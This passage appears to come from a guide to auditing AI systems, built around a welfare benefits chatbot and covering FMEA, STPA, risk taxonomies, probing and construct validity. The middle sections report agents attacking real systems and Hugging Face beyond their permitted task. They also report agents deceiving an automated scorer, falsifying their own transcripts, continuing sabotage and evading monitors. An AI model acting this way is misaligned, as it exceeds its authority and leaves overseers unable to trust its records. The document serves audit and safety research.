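Raji and colleagues build FMEA into a framework for audits that a company conducts on its own products before launch. The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The FMEA begins at the mapping stage, when the auditors identify and interview the people who built the system, and they use its priorities to decide what to test. They then update it with the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and finalise it at the reflection stage. Another of the framework's hypothetical cases is a tool for predicting child abuse. Before testing it, the auditors can see that a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. Third-party auditors can follow the same sequence, but if they can't interview the engineers, they have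 to infer the system's internal steps from documents and behaviour.

### Why the multiplied score can mislead

Multiplying the scores makes the ranking look more exact than the scores are. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that the three scales are ordinal, so a higher score is worse but the distance between scores has no fixed size. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The paper's numerical example fits two failures of the benefits chatbot.

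| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Product if severity rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts child maintenance as income and discourages an eligible claimant | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |
| Sends people to the telephone line with questions it could have answered | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |

The two failures get the same score, although one can cost a family its rent and the other wastes half an hour. If an analyst adds one point to the severity of each, the less harmful failure scores well above the other. The severity scores also understate the difference in harm. By the earlier estimates, a wrongly discouraged claimant lost $1,800 and a wasted application cost $40, a ratio of 45 to 1, but their severity scores of 8 and 3 have a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

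Many combinations of scores also give the same product. Three ten-point scales allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, and 24 of the combinations multiply to 120. Auditors can avoid most of these problems by keeping the three scores separate and examining every high-severity failure first, whatever its product. Where they have real estimates of frequency and cost, they can multiply those instead, because those numbers have fixed units.

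The UK government's guidance, published in September 2026, still has teams multiply a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. A catastrophe with the lowest likelihood therefore scores 5, the same as a negligible problem that is almost certain. The likelihood scale is also ambiguous for chatbots. Its lowest band is for events with a probability below 5%, but that probability depends on whether the team means one conversation or a year of them, so teams need to decide which they mean before they score anything. A failure that occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000 is unlikely to affect any given claimant but almost certain to affect somebody by the end of the week.

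### Failures between the parts

Some harms occur even when every step works as designed, because the people and components carrying out those steps fail to coordinate. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding such harms. Analysts start by listing the losses stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they consider what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

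For the benefits chatbot, one loss is that an eligible family goes without money. The welfare office's policy team controls the regulations in the search tool, the search tool supplies them to the chatbot, and the chatbot advises the claimant. If the policy team uploads the new income threshold three weeks after it takes effect, the chatbot can give wrong advice even if the search tool and the model both work correctly. The diagram would also show that the office gets no feedback about people who never applied, because it learns of mistakes through appeals, which only applicants can file.

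Rismani and colleagues ran both methods on the same product, a tool that professional artists use to generate images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such models, then analysed the preparation of training data, the integration of the model with its filters, and the artists' use of the tool. In these three areas, they identified 22, 14 and 11 failures with FMEA, and 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions with STPA. With both methods, they noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data could also remove new English words, including those of particular social groups. They noticed only with STPA that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to act on.

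The similar totals are weak evidence about which method is better, because one researcher led all six analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next. The difference in the kinds of risk found is more informative, because it follows from what each method has analysts look at. FMEA suits a team that knows one process well, while STPA needs someone with a view of the whole organisation. Practitioners consulted for *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI, particularly valued that STPA starts from harms. Neither method is prohibitively slow. Each analysis of one area took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, excluding workshops and interviews.

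### Ready-made lists of risks

Auditors could save time by starting from a published taxonomy, a classified list of known risks. *LLM Harms* (2025), for example, sorts the harms of language models into pre-deployment harms, direct harms from outputs, misuse, effects on society, and harms in particular applications. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) note that such lists range from ten entries to thousands. They argue that neither taxonomies nor benchmarks help much in deciding which risks matter for a particular use.

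*LITMUS* (2026) tries to close this gap automatically. The system breaks a use case into small tasks, pairs each with risks from a taxonomy and searches the scientific literature for evidence that the risk applies. Its results agreed well with those of human experts on a random subset. But it works best for risks that researchers have already documented and has trouble with others. For the benefits chatbot, it would probably find plenty of evidence about language bias but very little about claimants who have had to repay money to this welfare office.

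Every list also has a limited scope. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared a well-known list of security weaknesses in language-model applications with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list's scope, including misidentification by face recognition and discriminatory hiring tools. The study attributes this to how it gathered the incidents rather than to a fault in the list, which is fair because nobody designed the list for such harms. But an auditor who relied on the list to cover everything that can go wrong with AI would miss them.

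Taxonomies are most useful after the interviews. If an auditor shows claimants a list of risks at the outset, they may comment on the list instead of describing their own worries. After the interviews, the auditor can use the list to check for risks that nobody raised. For instance, one of the UK government's nine categories covers whether people can contest an output or seek redress. The matrix above has no column for that but probably should.

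### What depends on who is in the room

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a different group of people would have produced a different list, and the evidence supports it. Shebl and colleagues had two teams of hospital staff analyse how their hospitals used two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. Neither team had listed it, even though they were describing their own daily work. The sample is small, and staff don't report every mistake.

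Published analyses of similar medical procedures also vary in length. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that those for radiosurgery list from 86 to 409 failures. Some of this variation reflects differences in equipment and in how much of the process the analysts covered, so the range overstates how much teams disagree.

People also disagree about risks that have already been listed. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), groups of three annotators judged whether the listed risks of various AI uses were correct. They accepted 93% of the risks, but a standard measure of their agreement came to only 25%. That figure overstates their disagreement, because such measures tend to be low when nearly every answer is the same. Differences between social groups are harder to dismiss. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites an experiment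 in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. If auditors record only the majority's rating, they may leave out the view of the people most exposed to the harm.

Some of this variation is valuable, because people know different things. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) found that teenagers drew on their identities and experience when they looked for failures in AI systems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared risks listed in nearly half a million model cards by developers with those in a research repository and with harms in the news, and concluded that the three sources complement one another. Auditors can therefore get a fuller list by having two groups work separately and merging the results. Comparing the two lists also gives them a rough idea of how much each group missed. If the lists have little in common, there are probably many more risks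 to find.

Rankings are harder to merge than lists, and adding more experts doesn't necessarily help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds about 24 types of AI risk. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory, think tank or government AI agency, or three substantive research contributions. A welfare adviser with twenty years' experience of refused claims probably wouldn't have qualified. A larger crowd can also leave people out. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy of harms from comments on Reddit, whose users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated, and warns that it probably under-represents older people, women and people who don't speak English. For the benefits chatbot, that would weaken the evidence about the second row of the matrix.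 The auditors should therefore report who took part, who declined and where the groups disagreed.

### Token consultation and incomplete lists

Consultation can also be a formality. A welfare office could invite three claimants to a meeting, launch the chatbot unchanged, and then cite the meeting as proof that it had listened. The young people in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* worried about whether anyone would act on what they found. Even sincere organisers have trouble getting people to take part. Shebl and colleagues invited 70 staff, and 14 joined the two teams. When the researchers asked the other 56 to check the results, three replied. One of them pointed out that the teams had overlooked allergy checks and the recording of patients' weight and age.

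That reply shows that a late and poorly attended consultation can still be useful if someone acts on it. The auditors can make it easier to check whether anyone did by recording each concern, who raised it, what colour it received and what happened next. If they drop a concern, they should give the reason. They can also show participants the draft matrix and let them challenge the colours, so that a claimant who thinks a yellow cell should be red can argue for it. Paying people for their time and offering an interpreter would bring in some who otherwise couldn't come. The welfare office still wouldn't have to change the chatbot, but people could see if it had decided to ignore the claimants.

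No list of risks can be shown to be complete. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis is difficult to validate because it concerns failures that haven't happened yet. An auditor who has tested every red cell may therefore say that those failures are rare, but not that the system is safe. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of face-recognition audits, says the aim is to "expose blind spots rather than validate performance".

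The risk matrix is still worth making even though it is incomplete, because auditors who go straight to measurement also work from an incomplete list. That list is implicit in the benchmark they choose, and usually nobody has discussed it with claimants. Auditors can reasonably stop interviewing when several conversations in a row have added no serious risks, and reopen the matrix when complaints, a change in the law or hands-on probing of the chatbot reveal a new one.

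### Starting from the data instead

Auditors can also reverse the order by first running a statistical search for groups that a system treats differently, then having experts work out what the groups have in common. This is attractive when the auditors have many records but no data on ethnicity or other protected characteristics, which privacy law often prevents organisations from collecting.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this with the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. Between 2012 and 2023, the country's student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home really lived away from home. A simple set of rules gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Investigators used the scores to help decide whom to check.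 The rules contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and in 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

The researchers' software started with all the students in one group and repeatedly split whichever group varied most in the agency's high-risk labels. They held back a fifth of the data to check that the search hadn't produced the differences by chance. The 2014 data covered 214,599 students and yielded three groups. The rules had labelled 3% of the first group high-risk, 19% of the second and 50% of the third. Students in the third group were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The researchers then used aggregate figures from the national statistics office to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in the three groups, respectively, had a non-European migration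 background.

The search alone could not have established discrimination. DUO calculated its scores from the same three characteristics that the software used to form the groups, so differences between the groups were to be expected. The link to migration background came from official statistics. Whether the treatment was unlawful depends on whether the agency had a legitimate aim and used appropriate and necessary means. The researchers also chose what to measure. They compared high-risk labels because the agency knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students. An earlier audit had already found the disparity, so the study shows that the method can recover a known problem, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Still, the unequal treatment had gone unnoticed for over ten years, and a search like this in 2013 might have led somebody to ask why half of one group was labelled high-risk.

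A similar search of the benefits chatbot's logs might find a cluster of short messages with missing articles and unusual verb forms, to which the chatbot replies "probably ineligible" more often than usual. The auditors couldn't tell from the logs alone whether those claimants were ineligible. A caseworker could check some of their circumstances against the regulations, and an adviser might recognise the phrasing of people she helps every week. Starting from the logs, the auditors would then have reached the concern already in the matrix, that the chatbot tells eligible people they are ineligible and does so more often when they write in a second language.

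## Exploring the model by hand and with AI assistance

The top concern in the auditors' matrix is that the chatbot may wrongly discourage eligible people, and may do so more often when they write in a second language. The auditors don't yet know what triggers the failure, so they can't write a good test for it. They find out by exploratory probing, in which an auditor starts from a highly ranked concern, varies the prompts and settings, and reads the transcripts, which are full records of a model's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where available, written reasoning. She then sorts the failures into kinds and writes a hypothesis that someone else can test.

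### Probing one concern by hand

The failure analysis suggested one possible trigger, a claimant who calls child maintenance "a pension for my son". Suppose the benefit's income limit is $1,300 a month. The auditor poses as a claimant who earns $1,150, receives $200 in maintenance and uses that phrase. The chatbot adds the two amounts, gets $1,350 and tells her she probably doesn't qualify. The auditor then changes the message and compares the answers.

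| Message | Chatbot's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in uneven English | Wrong | The failure exists |
| Same, but with "child maintenance" for "pension" | Right | The word matters |
| Fluent English, still with "pension" | Wrong | Poor grammar isn't needed |
| Spanish, with *pensión* | Right | The confusion arises only in English |

She sends each version several times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently. If she has access to the settings, she also switches off the search tool to see whether the regulations it retrieves cause the mistake.

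The auditors had worried about second-language writers in general, but in these trials the chatbot handles uneven grammar well and misreads one ambiguous word. Second-language writers may still be the most affected, because a Spanish speaker is more likely to choose that word. The auditor therefore tries other words that the chatbot might misread in the same way before she narrows the concern.

She also reads the transcripts in which the final answer was right. For a claimant who earns $900 and mentions the same "pension", the chatbot calculates a total of $1,100. This is under the limit, so it correctly tells the claimant that she qualifies, but it has still misread her message. An auditor who checked only the final answers would miss this error.

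Some transcripts will contain unrelated failures. The chatbot might apply last year's limit in one, and in another calculate correctly but add that applying is hardly worth it. Sorting failures by type is useful because each type needs its own test and fix. The right categories depend on the system. For agents, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) uses two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. A chatbot that misreads a word would score zero on both, even though the mistake could leave a family unable to pay its rent.

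An auditor might hypothesise that when a claimant calls child maintenance a pension, and adding it would take her over the limit, the chatbot tells her she doesn't qualify. This hypothesis specifies a circumstance, a behaviour and a correct answer, and a later test could disprove it.

### What one failure establishes

A single confirmed transcript, like a successful red-team attack, shows that the chatbot can make this mistake but not how often claimants will encounter it. If the auditor tried 60 messages and 9 failed, that 15% failure rate would reflect her choice of messages more than the chatbot's reliability, because she picked awkward wordings and kept returning to those that failed. To estimate how often the mistake occurs in use, she needs a sample of messages like the ones claimants send.

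Published collections of failures have the same limitation. METR counted more than 100 solutions as cheating in a quick review of its own evaluations, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only the most interesting attempts. The list is good evidence of what agents can do, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, criticised research on scheming for overlooking this kind of problem. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute found in 2025 that many such evaluations relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. It compared them to the work of 1970s researchers who overinterpreted stories of chimpanzees using sign language. The criticism applies to weak conclusions more than to exploration itself. *Methodology for inferring propensities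 of LLMs*, by a member of an AISI team, distinguishes red-teaming-style searches for bad behaviour from research meant to support theories about what models will try to do. The latter also needs an account of how the model makes decisions.

A bad action doesn't show why the model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a model may do something alarming for benign reasons, and uses the term "model forensics" for the work of finding out why it acted that way. An auditor can look for the cause by changing one thing in the prompt and running it again. If removing a single instruction makes the behaviour much rarer, that instruction is at least part of the cause. Someone who read only the original transcripts might blame the model's character instead.

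Anthropic used a more elaborate version of this method after its Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they acted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite clearer signs that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

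A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack in the original incident once it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. Someone who read only the original transcript would have formed too favourable a view of the model.

The reruns also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July 2026 the company said the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what the models had written in their reasoning. It now thinks this reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but the correction is more credible because it went against the company's interests.

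### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack involved more transcripts than anyone could read. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, then invited them back twice. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

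The material consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had asked them to add.

| Question | What METR reported |
|---|---|
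| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To break into practice targets using one specified weakness in each |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main board on 8 July, worked together on ways to cheat, and turned to Hugging Face in large numbers on 11 July |
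| What was their reasoning? | They hoped to learn how the exercise was scored, and knew that the attack was out of bounds |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They worked hard to fool an automated scorer, but rarely reasoned about hiding from people |
| Did they collaborate? | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the exercise contribute? | Yes: many tasks were unintentionally impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

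The investigators concluded that most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer, while roughly 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' transcripts. This differs from early accounts, such as The Decoder's report in July that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Better protection for the answers would therefore have removed only part of the incentive.

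The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

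Many of the agents also helped one another to their own disadvantage. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. The investigators could see this only by reading the messages together with the private reasoning of the senders and recipients.

People who accept these facts still disagree about what they mean. One critic told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and said that talk of an AI going rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replied in the same article that agents had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. METR's findings give both views some support, because the exercise pushed agents towards cheating and the agents recognised that they were breaking its limits. Rerunning the research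 model on solvable tasks would help to distinguish between the two explanations, but the investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

### Checking what the auditors were not shown

Auditors who rely on transcripts from the auditee need to know how many are missing. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. The results suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

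OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team already had some of them. When the investigators traced another 100 random messages, they identified the likely author of 99 and, for 93 of those, the exact action that posted the message. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The extra material also changed the findings, because the investigators did not discover until this third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

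Some of the agents under investigation had tampered with their own transcripts, which are normally an auditor's best evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such falsifications. All those found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

The tracing check would work for the benefits chatbot too. If the welfare office gave the auditors 5,000 conversations, the auditors could ask a charity to find 50 claimants who remember using the chatbot and, with the claimants' consent, look for their conversations among the 5,000. If the office said it had handed over everything but the auditors found conversations for only 20 of the claimants, they would know to ask how the office had selected the conversations.

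The agreement also limited the investigation. OpenAI restricted it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the use of similar message boards in training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, so some readers of METR's report dispute that the investigation was independent.

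### The questions METR wanted to ask

METR had published a longer list of questions on 28 July, one day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* covers two areas, as The Decoder reports. One is the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

- which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards;
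- how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident;
- whether they tried to deceive people, and whether separate copies of a model colluded;
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The other is the root cause:

- whether particular runs of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour;
- whether it emerged suddenly or unexpectedly;
- whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with the cause.

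The August investigation covered most of the first group, except how well the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have gone further. It didn't cover anything in the second group, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. As a result, readers learned a great deal about what these agents did in one week of July but much less about what OpenAI's next model might do.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. To answer every question on the list, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's next investigation, into the Claude incidents, is longer. Anthropic has given it eight weeks, which the two can extend, and the agreement includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

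### Using a model to read the transcripts

Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches, each for one behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each search the model went through every transcript, listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. More copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up their conclusions. They produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check.

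GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The copy of Sol that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged its analysis substantially misleading. When the investigators had another copy review the episode, it replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

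The investigators saw no sign that either copy had lied and no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. The readers also made simpler mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. A later search for tampering found the 96 but missed others that the investigators knew about.

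Anthropic had similar problems. It first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, but the search missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission only when they assembled material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic also tested some newer monitors on the old transcripts. Those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

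METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without Sol. Auditors who use an AI reader therefore need ways to check its work. They could use a model from a different developer and ask it to judge an agent's actions with the written reasoning removed. They could also add transcripts with known faults and count how many the reader catches. In May 2026, Anthropic published SLEIGHT-Bench, which is suited to this test because it contains evasive transcripts that exploit the blind spots of monitoring models.

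### Petri and other auditing agents

An AI model can also do the probing. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. The user first writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what to explore. For the benefits chatbot, it might be: "Play a mother who calls child maintenance a pension. See whether the chatbot asks what she means before it tells her she doesn't qualify."

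An auditing model turns this into a conversation by writing the simulated user's messages and reacting to the replies. If the model under test calls a tool, the auditing model can make up the result, so the person running the audit doesn't have to build a working copy of the welfare office's systems. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for the behaviours that person cares about, and a person can start with the transcripts that scored worst.

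The main advantage over a fixed list of questions is that the simulated claimant can follow up, adding a detail or insisting if the chatbot hesitates, as a real claimant might. The auditors can also run hundreds of these conversations overnight. But a language model's imitation of uneven English may not resemble what claimants write, and the judge may get the benefit rules wrong. Petri also doesn't remove the need for the interviews and the matrix, because people write the seeds, and an auditor who had never heard of *pensión* would probably not have written that one.

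Anthropic has since extended the approach. According to its published summaries, Petri 2.0 (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. Bloom (December 2025) generates a set of evaluations to measure a trait that the user specifies. Abstractive red-teaming (March 2026) searches for whole categories of request that reliably make a model act out of character. It comes closer to what the human auditor did with the word "pension", because it describes when the failure occurs.

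Making tests realistic is the main difficulty for all these tools, because models can recognise tests. Anthropic measures how easily a reader can tell Petri's transcripts from records of real use, and has tried giving the auditing model resources from real deployments. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly (2026) built a version of Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish its transcripts from real ones.

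This kind of realism is hard to maintain. UK AISI also gave models the beginning of a transcript in which a model was already sabotaging research, and recorded whether they continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never did. But according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety research, every model classified all of these transcripts as tests when asked. The institute found no sabotage when it didn't supply the beginning, and it advises caution about the results because its methods cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. The percentages show that some models will continue sabotage that is already under way, but they don't measure how often this would happen in real use.

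### What people and automated auditors find

To measure how much an auditor misses, researchers have to plant faults and see which ones the auditor finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models trained for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't reveal the behaviour when asked. Some behaviours are subtle and others obvious, and the researchers used several training methods so that an auditor could not succeed by learning to recognise just one.

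Sheshadri and colleagues also built an auditing agent and compared how often it identified the hidden behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that worked well in isolation did not necessarily help the agent. For instance, a tool might bring up a revealing sentence that the agent fails to follow up. Auditors choosing software should therefore ask how many more faults an auditor finds with it, because its accuracy in a separate trial may be a poor guide. AuditBench is limited because the researchers planted the behaviours on purpose. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may be less distinct and harder to name.

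*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an experiment in which three of four teams of human auditors found the objective that researchers had trained into a model. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that its AI auditing agents had also uncovered hidden goals in tests.

A more direct comparison used 11 codebases from AI safety research that contained deliberate sabotage. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the best AI auditor scored 0.77 on a standard measure of detection, and that people working with AI assistance scored slightly lower. A score of 0.77 means that, given one sabotaged and one honest codebase, the auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither the AI auditor nor the people were reliable, and with only 11 sabotaged codebases, the small gap between them is weak evidence that the AI auditor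 was better.

People seem to do better when they have time to understand a particular system. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, also in three weeks. Neither exercise included an AI auditor for comparison, so one might have found the same problems faster.

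The Claude incidents are a harder test of auditing because nobody had planted the misbehaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic had reported that its methods for auditing models before release could catch one trained to sabotage the company openly. Yet its audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the incidents. Anthropic explains that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. When its researchers built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

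That is a reason to divide the work on the benefits chatbot by what each auditor does well. Advisers and claimants can supply the situations, since they know which ones go wrong in practice. An auditing agent can then turn each situation into a hundred conversations with different incomes, family circumstances and wordings. A caseworker should read the conversations the judge marked as failures and a random sample of those it passed, because the judge will pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the chatbot.

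## Turning a concern into a test

The auditors probed the benefits chatbot and found that it can misread the word "pension". They don't yet know how often it tells eligible people that they don't qualify, or whether it does so more often when people write in a second language, a concern near the top of the ethical matrix. To measure this, the auditors have to make six choices.

| Choice | What the auditors decide |
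|---|---|
| Concept | Wrongly discouraging eligible people from applying |
| What counts as an instance | The chatbot tells an eligible person that she doesn't qualify, or probably doesn't |
| Population of inputs | Opening messages from people who qualify under this year's rules |
| Comparison | The same facts in fluent and in second-language English |
| Scorer | Two caseworkers working separately, and a third who settles disagreements |
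| Threshold for concern | Failures in more than 5% of answers to either version, or a gap of more than 2 percentage points |

The thresholds are judgements, but the auditors can relate them to harm. The 5% limit matches the assumed error rate of caseworkers on the telephone. About 2,000 eligible people a year write to this chatbot in a second language, so a gap of 2 percentage points would mean it discourages 40 more of them than it would if they wrote fluently.

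The auditors write down all six choices before they collect any answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends this practice, called preregistration. It even recommends drafting the results report before starting work on the model. Auditors who look at the answers first may unintentionally choose the definition of failure that gives the more striking result. The auditee also should not make the choices alone. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's.

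### Whether the test measures what it names

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face the same problem, because concepts such as "reasoning" or "demeaning text" are abstract and their meanings are open to dispute. They borrow a framework from social science that has four levels. For the benefits chatbot, these might be:

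- the background concept, which is everything that claimants, caseworkers and managers might mean by "the chatbot puts people off";
- the systematised concept, an explicit definition such as "tells an eligible person that she doesn't qualify";
- the measurement instruments, including the scoring instructions and the scorers;
- the measurements, such as 24 failures in 400 answers.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often go straight from a vague concept to a measuring instrument. The instrument then contains a definition that nobody has stated or debated. If auditors write the definition down separately, people who would never read the test's code can still object to it. Wallach and colleagues' main example is a test for text that demeans social groups. Disabled people might point out that the test's definition leaves out calling them "inspirational".

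*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common threats to construct validity. The first is measuring only part of the concept. If every test case involved a single person with a steady wage, the auditors would learn nothing about how the chatbot handles shared custody or irregular earnings. The second is measuring something else along with the concept. If the second-language messages left out a child or a source of income, the auditors might blame the chatbot's grasp of English for a mistake caused by missing information. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar check to research on dangerous behaviour, such as whether a test for strategic deception can distinguish it from sycophancy, the tendency to say what users want to hear.

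Many published tests come with no evidence that they measure what they are meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The benchmarks date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may be better.

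The auditors can also compare their results with evidence from outside the test. If the chatbot fails most often on cases involving child maintenance, the charity's advisers should be seeing more people with child maintenance whom the chatbot has discouraged. If they aren't, either the test is measuring something else or those people aren't reaching the charity.

### Four hundred cases, each written twice

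The auditors draw 400 approved applications at random from last year's files, and a caseworker confirms that each applicant would also qualify under this year's rules, so the correct answer is always "qualifies". Random selection matters because test designers often use whatever data is readily available. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on such data, and others did so in part. They give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

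The files may also miss some circumstances, because people who gave up after a discouraging answer never applied. The auditors can ask the charity how its clients differ from the people in the files, then report any difference they can't correct for.

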